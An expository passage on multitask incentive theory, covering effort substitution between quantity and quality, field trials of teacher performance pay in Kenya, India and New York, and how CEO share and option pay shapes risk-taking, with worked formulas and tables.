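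The agent's cost of effort is C(e₁, e₂). C₁ is the cost of a little more e₁, and C₁₂ is how much C₁ rises when e₂ rises. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, so the more careful a worker is being, the more of a strain it is to go faster.

Unlike the agent in the one-task model, this agent doesn't dislike all work. Someone on a flat wage may work to avoid boredom or because they care about the firm, and they stop only when more effort would become a burden. At that point, C₁ and C₂ are both zero.

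Now let the principal pay a fixed wage plus b for each unit of measured quantity, with the same noise as before.

1. The agent raises e₁ until its marginal cost equals the reward, so C₁ = b. Quality earns nothing, so C₂ has to stay at zero.
2. Each extra unit of e₁ pushes C₂ up by C₁₂. The agent brings C₂ back to zero by cutting e₂, and each unit cut lowers it by C₂₂. An extra unit of e₁ therefore comes with a loss of C₁₂/C₂₂ units of e₂.
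3. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the principal of one more unit of each effort. Another unit of e₁ is then worth B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.
4. A larger b also makes the agent's income riskier, and the principal has to pay for that, as in the one-task model.

The best incentive strength balances these effects:

b* = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The bracketed term in the denominator measures how steeply the cost of e₁ rises once the agent has adjusted e₂. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the quality terms drop out of the formula. If B₁ and C₁₁ also equal 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + rσ²), the answer from the one-task model.

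The formula implies that a principal can't choose the right bonus for quantity by studying quantity alone. Counting output more accurately doesn't solve this problem, because the noise σ² appears only in the denominator. If the numerator is zero, the best bonus is zero even when the count is perfect. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for quantity on its own.

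### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in quantity effort and quality effort from their levels under a flat wage, and let these changes cost the worker

½x₁² + ½x₂² + k·x₁x₂,

where k is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the tasks compete. With a bonus of b on quantity, the worker's two conditions are x₁ + k·x₂ = b and x₂ + k·x₁ = 0. Solving them gives

x₁ = b/(1 − k²) and x₂ = −k·b/(1 − k²).

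With k = 0.5 and b = 1, quantity effort rises by 1.33 and quality effort falls by 0.67. If a unit of quantity effort is worth 1 to the employer and a unit of quality effort is worth v, the gross gain is

x₁ + v·x₂ = (1 − v·k)·b/(1 − k²).

At k = 0.5, this is zero when quality is worth twice as much as quantity (v = 2), because the lost quality then cancels the extra output. The worker's extra effort also costs ½b²/(1 − k²). Without noise, joint surplus is largest when the bonus is b = 1 − v·k.

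| Value of quality (v) | Best bonus | Joint surplus at the best bonus | Joint surplus at a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.17 | −1.33 |

The surplus is the change compared with a flat wage. An employer who ignores quality would choose a bonus of 1 in every row. At v = 1 that bonus brings no benefit, and at v = 2 it leaves the employer and the worker clearly worse off than with no bonus.

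The negative bonus in the last row is a charge on each finished unit, meant to slow workers down so that they take more care. It would work badly if workers could avoid it by hiding some of their output. In that case, a flat wage may be the employer's best option.

This version of the model doesn't explain why the Chinese piece-rate workers responded so little. Effort changes in proportion to b, so an extra bonus should have the same effect whether or not a worker already earns a piece rate. Hong and colleagues get a smaller response by assuming that the cost of going faster rises more and more steeply. They speculate that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit.

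### When a fixed wage is best

In the worked example, the best bonus shrinks gradually as quality becomes more valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a more extreme case, in which how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention the agent gives to all their tasks. An hour is then equally tiring on any task, so even a tiny reward for one task draws all of the agent's attention to it.

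Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who remodels a home. The client can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether they are courteous or attentive to detail, and the job is worthless if those qualities are missing altogether. A bonus for punctuality would make the builder neglect everything else. With a fixed fee, the builder does as much work as they are happy to do and doesn't mind how they divide it, so the client can ask for a sensible mix. The fixed fee is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial projects are more standardised, so their buyers can specify and check quality.

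The argument assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without being paid for each piece of it, since otherwise a fixed fee would achieve nothing. The argument also describes an extreme case, and the Chinese workers were not close to it. Those on an hourly wage made more mistakes when they had a bonus, but they did not abandon quality altogether.

### Other ways to protect the unmeasured task

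An employer who wants to keep a strong bonus can change which tasks the job includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer dividing many small tasks between two equally able workers should make only one worker responsible for each task, because otherwise both bear the risk of its noisy measure. The employer should also put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the others in a second job, with weaker incentives and somewhat lighter work. For example, a factory might pay machine operators by the piece and employ someone else on a flat wage to maintain the machines. However, it can't always make one worker responsible for speed and another for care, because the same hand movement may require both.

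An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the job, such as private business during working hours. Banning such activities is often easier than limiting them. Suppose an hour of work is worth 12 to the employer, and t hours of private business are worth 20t − 5t² to the employee. If the employee earns 10 for each hour of work, they spend one hour on private business, because any more would bring in less than 10 an hour. That hour brings the employee 15 and costs the employer 12, so their combined gain is higher if the employer allows it. If the employee earns only 2 for each hour of work, they spend 1.8 hours on private business. This brings them 19.8 but costs the employer 21.6 in lost work, so their combined gain is higher under a ban.

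People should therefore have more freedom when their incentives are strong and face more rules when their work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement.

Another option is to change who owns the equipment. For example, a delivery van loses value with use, by an amount that is hard to measure. If the company owns the van, paying the driver for each delivery encourages them to wear it out, so a flat wage is best in the model. If the driver owns the van, they bear the loss in value themselves. They then need high pay for each delivery, or they would look after the van too well and deliver too little.

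This would explain the contrast between fast-food franchisees and the managers of company-owned restaurants. Only the franchisee benefits from the restaurant's future value and so needs a strong incentive for current sales to balance that benefit. But ownership exposes the agent to changes in the asset's value. Employment is therefore more attractive when the agent dislikes risk, or when either the asset's value or the measure of output is noisy. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry, where firms tend to employ their own salespeople when individual sales are hard to measure, instead of using independent representatives.

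### Why many studies find little loss of quality

Most studies of pay for quantity find a small loss of quality or none. The best known, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), is about Safelite, a large American company that fits car windscreens. When Safelite switched its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate, output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose. An earlier version (Lazear, 1996) reports a total increase of 36%, and of 20% for a given installer. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, because piece rates attract and keep faster workers.

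But Safelite also penalised its installers for bad work. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it in their own time and pay for the new glass before taking on any more paid jobs. Under another Safelite system, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair without pay, so careless installers faced pressure from their colleagues. Lazear warns that the case for piece rates was unusually strong here, because the company could easily count output and trace faults.

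The two-task example shows what such a penalty does. Let the worker earn b₁ for each unit of quantity effort, and let b₂ be what they save in penalties for each unit of quality effort. Then

x₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²) and x₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²).

Quality stays the same when b₂ = k·b₁. With k = 0.5, the incentive for quality needs to be only half as strong as the incentive for quantity. Quantity effort then rises by b₁ instead of 1.33·b₁, so the employer gives up a quarter of the speed-up to maintain quality. If the employer checks only some of the work, the fine has to be larger. It must be five times as large when the employer checks 10% of the work as when they check 50%.

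Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested this combination on 60 university students in Shenzhen, who typed in answers from survey questionnaires. The same answers had already been entered for another project, so a computer could find nearly every mistake. The students earned a time rate for the first half of the experiment, then a piece rate with fines for mistakes. Each day, a randomly chosen half of the students had a 50% chance of being checked, and the others had a 10% chance. Output rose after the switch to the piece rate. Among the students checked more often, it rose less, but quality improved. Piece rates therefore need not damage quality, at least where an employer can find mistakes cheaply and fine workers for them.

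People sometimes seem to maintain quality without being rewarded for it if someone can observe it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, using tasks whose quality the managers could observe. A bonus for quantity did not reduce quality in that experiment. They also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. But their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

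A worker who wants to keep a job, or a referee who wants an editor's good opinion, has a reason to care about quality even when pay doesn't depend on it. A reward can thus cover more than the written contract suggests. This would explain why Hong and colleagues found a loss of quality where others did not, but the evidence is indirect. Their experiment did not vary whether managers could see quality, and its bonus lasted only a day, which is too short to tell whether employers would eventually notice the extra defects and respond. The comparison with Hossain and List also involves different tasks.

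Checking quality costs money, and penalizing defects reduces the extra output gained from a piece rate, so an employer may prefer to drop the piece rate. Heywood and colleagues cite a case study of a shoe manufacturer that did so. Its productivity fell, but quality and profitability rose.

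## Teachers rewarded for test scores

Test scores are harder to judge as a measure than a count of finished clocks, which leaves out how well the clocks work. Almost everything a teacher does affects test scores, but not in proportion to how much the pupils learn. An hour spent on how to guess in a multiple-choice exam may raise scores as much as an hour spent on fractions, while adding very little to pupils' understanding. A school authority needs to know how closely test scores match what it wants before it decides how much to pay for them.

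### How closely a measure matches a goal

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. His model, which goes back to a paper from 1992, extends the one-task model to several activities. Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into topics that often come up in the exam and effort a₂ into the rest of the syllabus. The benefit to the school authority is

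f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the values of one more unit of each effort. The exam score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus noise with variance σ². Effort costs the teacher ½(a₁² + a₂²), or |a|²/2 for short, and the authority pays a fixed wage plus b for each point of the score.

1. The teacher raises each effort until its marginal cost equals what it earns. This gives a₁ = b·g₁ and a₂ = b·g₂, or a = b·g. The benefits f don't appear, so the measure alone determines how the teacher divides the effort.
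2. The benefit is then b·(f·g), the effort costs b²|g|²/2, and the risk costs ½·r·σ²·b², as in the one-task model.
3. Joint surplus is therefore b·(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²), which is largest at

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

If there is no risk, the surplus at b* is (f·g)²/(2|g|²). The best conceivable surplus is |f|²/2, which a teacher would produce by choosing a = f. Dividing one by the other gives

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

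where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the right bonus achieves the whole surplus. If they are at right angles, no bonus achieves anything. The length of g matters only for the choice of b. Marking the exam out of 200 instead of 100 doubles g, and the authority can halve the bonus per point to compensate.

For example, suppose both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), but the exam responds three times as strongly to the first, g = (3, 1). Then f·g = 4 and |g|² = 10, so b* = 0.4.

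| Bonus per point (b) | Effort on exam topics | Effort on the rest | Benefit | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At an angle of about 27 degrees, the best bonus achieves 80% of the ideal surplus. Halving the bonus loses a quarter of that surplus, and doubling it loses all of it. A bonus of 1, which would be right if the exam matched the goal exactly, is worse than no bonus.

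At b = 1, the harm comes from too much work on exam topics, where the last unit of effort is a burden of 3 to the teacher and is worth 1. Effort substitution isn't the cause, since the bonus raises both efforts and the teacher puts the ideal amount into the rest of the syllabus.

Noise reduces the surplus further. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the attainable fraction of the ideal surplus is cos²θ times 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²). If rσ² = 10 in the example, the second factor is a half, the best bonus falls to 0.2, and the surplus is 40% of the ideal.

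Budde also shows that the cosine formula can give the wrong answer when one activity makes another easier or harder. Suppose the authority values only explanation, and the exam responds equally to explanation and drill. The squared cosine is then a half. But if drill makes explanation easier, so that effort costs a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂, the right bonus achieves three quarters of the ideal surplus. If drill made explanation harder, it would achieve less than half. The relevant angle is between the efforts the bonus produces and the ideal efforts, which depends on the teacher's costs as well as on the exam.

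### Why correlation is a poor guide

The model shows why a measure that has gone along with the goal in the past can still be unsafe to reward. Even if schools with high scores also produce capable adults, paying for scores may not be safe.

We can add a term u to the benefit and a term v to the score for everything the teacher doesn't control, such as pupils' home circumstances. If all teachers on flat pay work in much the same way, differences between schools come only from u and v, and the correlation between benefit and score shows how u and v move together. It contains no information about f and g, which determine what teachers do once their pay depends on the score.

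If u and v are identical while f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), the score predicts the benefit perfectly when there is no bonus, but any bonus produces only worthless effort. If f and g are the same but u and v are large and unrelated, the score hardly predicts the benefit, yet a bonus of 1 gets ideal effort from a teacher who doesn't mind risk. Real teachers do differ in how they work, but the correlation then reflects the mix of activities they chose without the reward.

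According to Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), Daniel Koretz estimated that a teacher incentive programme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, and by much less on another test. (A rise of 0.1 standard deviations takes a pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.) Two school tests would normally rank pupils similarly, so either one would probably have passed a check made before the programme.

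### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

Glewwe and colleagues tested an incentive programme that the Dutch charity International Child Support ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. They chose 50 schools at random from 100 that the government considered in need of help. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 could win a prize if their school's pupils did well, or improved, on the district exams in seven subjects. The prizes were goods such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical monthly salary. Teachers at 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

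The charity worried that teachers would push weak pupils out before the exam, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave those who missed the exam 0 in English and 15 out of 100 in every other subject, less than a pupil would probably get by guessing.

By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. About two thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, which cost a family about $2 to enter. For every 100 pupils, seven more took the exam, and each counted for about 38 points instead of about 13, adding roughly 175 points in total. The 59 or so who would have taken it anyway scored about 1.7 points more each, adding roughly 100. The low score for pupils who missed the exam was meant to stop schools from pushing pupils out. The dropout rate did not change, but the rule made getting more pupils to sit the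 exam the easiest way to win a prize.

The other third came from higher exam scores, which rose by 0.14 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant effect. The charity also set its own tests in all 100 schools, with no prizes attached. In the second year, when most questions on these tests were fill-in-the-blank, the estimated effect was close to zero. Pupils in programme schools gained on the few harder multiple-choice questions relative to the fill-in ones, which suggests they had learnt not to leave blanks.

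The teachers' behaviour fits this pattern. They were absent about 20% of the time before the programme, and their attendance did not improve during it. According to their pupils, they set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. A year after the prizes ended, the schools in the programme no longer had a lead on the prize formula.

The evidence that the gains were narrow is good but not conclusive. The estimates for the rewarded and unrewarded tests differ by less than their margin of error. Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to wider learning and cannot rule out moderate improvements in it. The teachers seem to have added exam preparation without taking time from ordinary teaching.

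### Bonuses for improvement in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a more favourable result from 300 rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus for their own pupils' improvement in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 schools had no bonus. The rate was 500 rupees (then about $11) for each percentage point of improvement, except that the first 5 points earned nothing in the first year. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary.

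After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, two subjects that carried no bonus. They did better on questions that no earlier test had used, questions that weren't multiple choice, and questions that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form.

Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for each pupil's progress in maths and Telugu, the bonus schools had no further advantage in science and social studies. The gains in those two subjects therefore don't mean that teachers worked harder on them. A child who reads better can presumably also follow a science book. In the model's terms, effort on basic reading has a high f as well as a high g.

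How the teachers achieved this is less clear. As in Kenya, they came to school no more often, and classroom observers saw no difference in how they taught. In interviews, however, 64% of teachers in the bonus schools reported special preparation for the tests, such as extra homework, practice tests and lessons after school, against 32% elsewhere. These reports may not be reliable, because 75% of the teachers interviewed in the Kenyan trial also said they set more homework, and their pupils' answers did not confirm it. But in India, the pupils of teachers who reported extra lessons or practice tests improved more, which makes the teachers' answers more believable.

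### School-wide bonuses in New York

New York City ran a much larger programme from 2007 to 2010, at a cost of about $75 million. *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) evaluated it by comparing 233 schools that were randomly invited to take part with 163 that were not. A school earned $3,000 for each unionised staff member if it met its annual target, and $1,500 if it got at least 75% of the way there.

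The target combined several measures. In primary and middle schools, pupils' progress on state exams made up 60% of the school's score, their level of performance 25%, surveys of parents, pupils and teachers 10%, and attendance 5%. Each school could divide its bonus as it liked, except by seniority, but more than 80% of the schools paid the same amount to at least 85% of their teachers.

The bonus did not raise test scores. In primary schools, the estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. In middle schools, pupils lost 0.046 standard deviations a year in maths and 0.030 in reading, both statistically significant. Fryer also found no meaningful change in outcomes that the bonus didn't directly cover, such as pupils' behaviour, teachers' absences and teacher retention. The city nevertheless paid the full bonus to 104 of 198 participating schools in the first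 year and 154 of 191 in the second.

Teachers' own answers to the survey counted towards the bonus, so the easiest way to raise a school's score was to answer more favourably. The programme did not change their answers, which suggests that New York's teachers hardly responded to the incentive, in either helpful or harmful ways.

### Why the results differ

The programmes differed in how many teachers shared each reward. If a bonus depends on the average of N teachers' results, each teacher receives about 1/N of what their own effort adds, as when farmers divide a harvest.

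| Programme | Teachers whose results decided one reward | Effect on rewarded tests | Effect on unrewarded tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, individual bonus | 1 | +0.28 after two years | Science +0.11, social studies +0.18 (both bonus types together) |
| India, school bonus | About 3 | +0.15 after two years | As above |
| Kenya | About 6 | +0.14 in the second year | About 0 |
| New York | About 60 | −0.01 to −0.05 a year | None reported |

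The effects, measured in standard deviations, are smaller in larger groups. In *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes*, Turner and Goodman found the same tendency within New York, where maths scores rose slightly in the schools whose teachers had the least opportunity to rely on each other's work.

Group size can't be the whole explanation, because a Nashville trial that Fryer describes offered individual maths teachers up to $15,000 and also found no effect. The size of the reward explains even less, since the bonuses in India were modest and the Kenyan prizes were worth a similar fraction of a salary. Fryer suspects that American schemes are too complicated for teachers to predict what their effort will earn. An Indian teacher knew that one more percentage point was worth 500 rupees, whereas a low-ranked primary school in New York had to gain 17.5 points on its report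 card, most of which depended on how it compared with similar schools. In one of Fryer's examples, a school that moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its peer group gains 1 point for doing so in attendance, 5 in performance and 12 in progress, so it would have to make all three jumps to reach the target. In Nashville, too, a teacher earned nothing unless their pupils' gains reached the 80th percentile in the district.

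This explanation fits the null results, but no trial has tested it by varying only the complexity of a scheme. It also can't explain why results on unrewarded tests differed so much between Kenya and India, even though teachers in both countries responded to the rewards.

Before their trial, Muralidharan and Sundararaman had two reasons to hope that a bonus would work in India. About a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching, so there was little good work for a bonus to displace. Indian schools also already centred on exams, so good teaching and exam preparation may differ little there. But teachers were absent almost as often in Kenya, where schools also centre on exams, so neither reason clearly distinguishes India from Kenya.

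The details of the measure seem a more promising explanation for the different results. Kenyan teachers could gain a lot by persuading a pupil to sit an exam that counted towards the prizes. In India, the tests took place at the school, and a missing pupil counted as having made no progress, a much smaller penalty. The Indian bonus also depended on two basic subjects that help pupils with everything else, while the Kenyan prizes covered seven, including some in which pupils can cram facts. However, the Indian study may also have been more likely to find wide gains, because some of its unrewarded questions were multiple choice. Glewwe and colleagues note that exam technique could have helped with those.

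Fryer et al. (2022) still describe the evidence on teacher incentives as mixed. The four programmes here are at least consistent with the idea that the result depends on which way of raising the measure takes teachers the least effort.

### Pass marks and falsified answers

Sometimes the easiest way to raise test scores is to change the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, using scores on the Iowa Test, a standardised exam. Their method flags classrooms where scores jump unexpectedly and the pupils' answers also show suspicious patterns, such as an identical run of correct answers across the class.

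Chicago relied on penalties rather than bonuses. Glewwe and colleagues describe how the city held back pupils with low scores and put their schools and teachers on probation. In a separate study, Brian Jacob found that the resulting gains were largest in the skills the high-stakes exam tested, and that some schools raised their scores by moving more pupils into special education.

Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of primary school classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they warn especially about rules with a sharp cut-off.

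A cut-off concentrates the whole reward on the few points around it. Suppose a teacher earns 3,000 if the class average reaches 60. At an average of 59, one more point is worth 3,000, so altering a few answer sheets is very tempting. At 40 or 75, one more point earns nothing, so the bonus gives the teacher no reason to cheat or to teach better. Pass marks for individual pupils have a similar effect. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite research that found that American teachers whose schools needed a certain number of pupils to pass concentrated on those near the pass mark and neglected the strongest and weakest.

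Baker's model shows how much falsification can damage a good measure. Let f = g = (1, 1), so that the exam is a perfect measure and the best bonus is 1. Then add a third activity, altering answers, which teaches nothing but raises the score by 2 per unit. This gives f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 1, 2), and cos²θ falls from 1 to 1/3. The best bonus also falls to 1/3, and keeping it at 1 turns a surplus of 1 into a loss of 1. If supervision cuts the effect of altering answers from 2 to 0.5, the best bonus rises to about 0.89, so guarding against falsification allows stronger incentives.

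In the Indian programme, outside teams of five gave the tests in each school, checked the pupils' identities, and marked the papers at a central location the same day. The bonus rose linearly with the average gain of all pupils, apart from a 5-point threshold in the first year. The designers never lowered a target after scores fell, to stop teachers from accepting a bad year in return for an easier target. They found two cases of cheating in two years. The Kenyan exams also had outside monitors, and one school was caught colluding with them.

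### Keeping the weights secret

Supervision prevents forged answers, but it doesn't stop a teacher from concentrating on whatever the exam rewards most. An old remedy is to keep people uncertain about what will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when the benefits of this uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

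In one model, a principal wants an agent to work on two tasks, but only the agent knows which task it finds easier. Let the principal be a school and the agent a teacher of maths and science, who finds effort on the harder subject λ times as burdensome as effort on the easier one. If the school publishes equal weights for the two subjects, the teacher works only on the easier one. The school can't fix this by paying λ times as much for the harder subject, because it doesn't know which that is. Offering two contracts and letting teachers choose also fails. The contract that pays extra for science is meant for teachers who find science hard, but it is even more attractive to those who find it easy, and they would then teach only science.

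Instead, let the school announce that it will pay for only one subject and pick it by tossing a coin at the end of the year. A teacher who has worked only on maths now receives either a large bonus or none. One who has worked equally on both receives about the same either way, so a teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to balance the two. If b is the reward per unit in the chosen subject, and the teacher works on both, the remaining gap between the two efforts is

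ln(λ) / (r·b).

The gap shrinks as the teacher's risk aversion (r) or the reward grows. The efforts below are for λ = 1.2 and b = 1. The published weights in the first row are set to produce the same total effort cost.

| Scheme | Effort on the easier subject | Effort on the harder subject |
|---|---|---|
| Equal published weights | 0.45 | 0 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Coin toss, r = 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
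| Coin toss, r = 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The coin toss encourages this balance but exposes the teacher to more risk, because luck in the two test results partly averages out only when both count toward the bonus. In this example, if luck in the two subjects is unrelated, the cost of bearing it is about 2.4 times as high as with a bonus on both. The toss itself adds a further cost, which is small when the teacher has balanced the two subjects. The school can reduce both costs by giving the other subject a smaller weight instead of none, but this also weakens the teacher's reason to balance.

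Ederer and colleagues find that publishing the weights is better than keeping them secret if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent is not risk-averse enough, or if the principal has little need for the agent to balance effort between the tasks. Secrecy works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, when the measures contain little noise, or when the noise affects both measures alike.

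The small size of teachers' bonuses may be the main obstacle to using random or secret weights. Muralidharan and Sundararaman calculate that, under one assumption about risk aversion, tying 3% of pay to results adds risk equivalent to losing at most about 0.1% of base pay. With a bonus this small, teachers would need little compensation for the risk of having the weights set by a coin toss, but they would also have little reason to reduce that risk by balancing their work. Keeping the weights secret also can't protect the teaching of anything the school doesn't test.

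When a coin toss decides which subject is rewarded, a teacher still knows exactly what each subject will pay if it is chosen, so extra work on either raises the expected bonus. New York's experience doesn't count against this kind of secrecy, because the teachers who did nothing there couldn't tell what their effort would earn.

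## Executives paid in shares and expected to serve wider goals

Baker's model of teachers' pay leaves out what the agent would do without a reward. Chief executives (CEOs) usually have their own views about how to run a company, and some care more than their shareholders do about the climate, their employees or a new technology. Boards still tie their pay mainly to the share price. Whether that is a mistake depends on how strong the reward is and how it combines with what the executive already wants.

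### How strongly pay follows the share price

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a CEO's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. They counted pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. In terms of the sharecropping model, the CEO's share was about a third of one percent.

Clementi and Cooley (2023), in *CEO Compensation*, repeated the exercise for 8,630 American CEOs between 1994 and 2020 and found a median of $15. The median fell from $17 before 2008 to $13 afterwards. The rise from $3.25 is hard to interpret because the newer data include many smaller companies, whose CEOs tend to own a larger fraction of the stock.

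A 1.5% share is a weak incentive against waste, since a CEO who spends $1 million of the company's money on an unnecessary jet loses only about $15,000. But many of a CEO's decisions affect the value of the whole company, and for those the incentive looks much stronger. Clementi and Cooley estimate that the median CEO gains about $160,000 from a 1% return to shareholders, so a strategy that adds 10% would bring about $1.6 million.

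Most of this incentive comes from shares and options the CEO already holds. Among hired CEOs of the smallest companies, an extra 1% for shareholders changes salary, bonus and other immediate income by about $5,000, and deferred pay by about $111,000. Reported annual pay is therefore a poor guide to incentive strength. Median CEO pay in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, rose by 11.8% to $6.7 million in 2025 filings, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). These figures are based on the value of shares when the company grants them, so they don't show what the CEO gains or loses when the share price moves.

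The way boards set share grants can weaken the link between a CEO's wealth and the share price. Suppose a board matches its competitors by granting $6 million in shares every year. At a price of $100, the CEO receives 60,000 shares, and if the price halves, the next grant is 120,000. *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* (Ferrari, Jain and colleagues, 2024) finds that this practice makes CEOs' wealth less sensitive to the share price in the long term, even though larger grants strengthen the incentive in the short term.

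### Options and risk

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the executive gains if the share price rises above that level but doesn't bear the loss if it falls below. Suppose the share price and the option's fixed price are both 100. A safe plan would raise the share price to 110, while a risky plan would take it to 160 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 105. An executive who owns a share does better on average with the safe plan, but one who owns an option gains 10 from the safe plan and an average of 30 from the risky one.

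More options can also reduce risk-taking. If the share price has reached 300, the option loses almost as much value as a share does when the price falls, so a CEO who dislikes risk may become more cautious with each additional option.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, measured the net effect of option grants on CEO risk-taking using multi-year pay plans. The rules of these plans cause large jumps in grants at times that have little to do with the company's situation. Granting 10% more options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, largely because the company borrowed more.

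Other researchers have studied a 2005 change in US accounting rules that made options less attractive to companies, and they disagree about its effect on risk-taking. *CEO compensation incentives and playing it safe* reports that total risk fell by 8% at the affected companies, which moved into safer lines of business and closed riskier ones. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, found little sign of such an effect. Companies were also replacing options with shares in these years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having fewer options.

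Options have become less important. Since 2013, according to Clementi and Cooley, the median CEO's package has contained no options worth exercising at the current share price. Yet pay still responds more to gains than to losses. In the smallest companies, a 1% gain for shareholders brings the CEO about $217,000, while a 1% loss costs the CEO about $43,000.

### Hiring someone who disagrees

Shareholders may also want things that the share price captures poorly, such as lower pollution. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that a company in this position can gain by hiring an executive who disagrees with it.

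In the model, an executive divides a fixed amount of money or time between profit, which the company measures well, and social and environmental impact, which it measures badly. The fraction that goes to profit is a. The company's preferred baseline is a*, and the executive would choose α without a reward. The company loses k(a − a*)²/2 when a differs from a*, and the executive loses c(a − α)²/2 when a differs from α. An executive with a high c is hard to move away from α.

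The best split of resources between profit and impact depends on circumstances that only the executive can see. Let ε be the amount that a unit of resources devoted to profit adds to measured profit, where ε averages 1. In the simplest version, the company pays the executive b per unit of measured profit and nothing for impact.

1. The executive chooses a to make b·a·ε − c(a − α)²/2 as large as possible.
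2. Moving a little more to profit earns b·ε and costs c(a − α). The executive stops where these are equal, at a = α + b·ε/c.
3. Since ε averages 1, the average allocation is α + b/c.

A stronger reward makes the executive respond more to ε, as the company wants, but it also moves the average allocation further towards profit than the company wants. Suppose the company wants an average of 0.5 and b/c is 0.2. An executive who agrees with the company (α = 0.5) will put 0.7 into profit on average. An executive who would choose 0.3 without a reward will put in 0.5, the average the company wants.

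The company pays no more for the biased executive. It has to compensate executives for moving away from their own preferred split, and the reward moves both executives the same distance, b·ε/c.

Suppose c = 0.8 and k = 1, and ε is equally likely to be 0.5 (a bad year for profit) or 1.5 (a good year). Profit is measured accurately, and a unit of resources devoted to impact always produces 1. The last column gives the change in output minus the costs of departing from both parties' preferred splits, compared with an unbiased executive on a flat wage.

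| Executive's own choice (α) | b/c | Allocation to profit, bad year | Allocation to profit, good year | Average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

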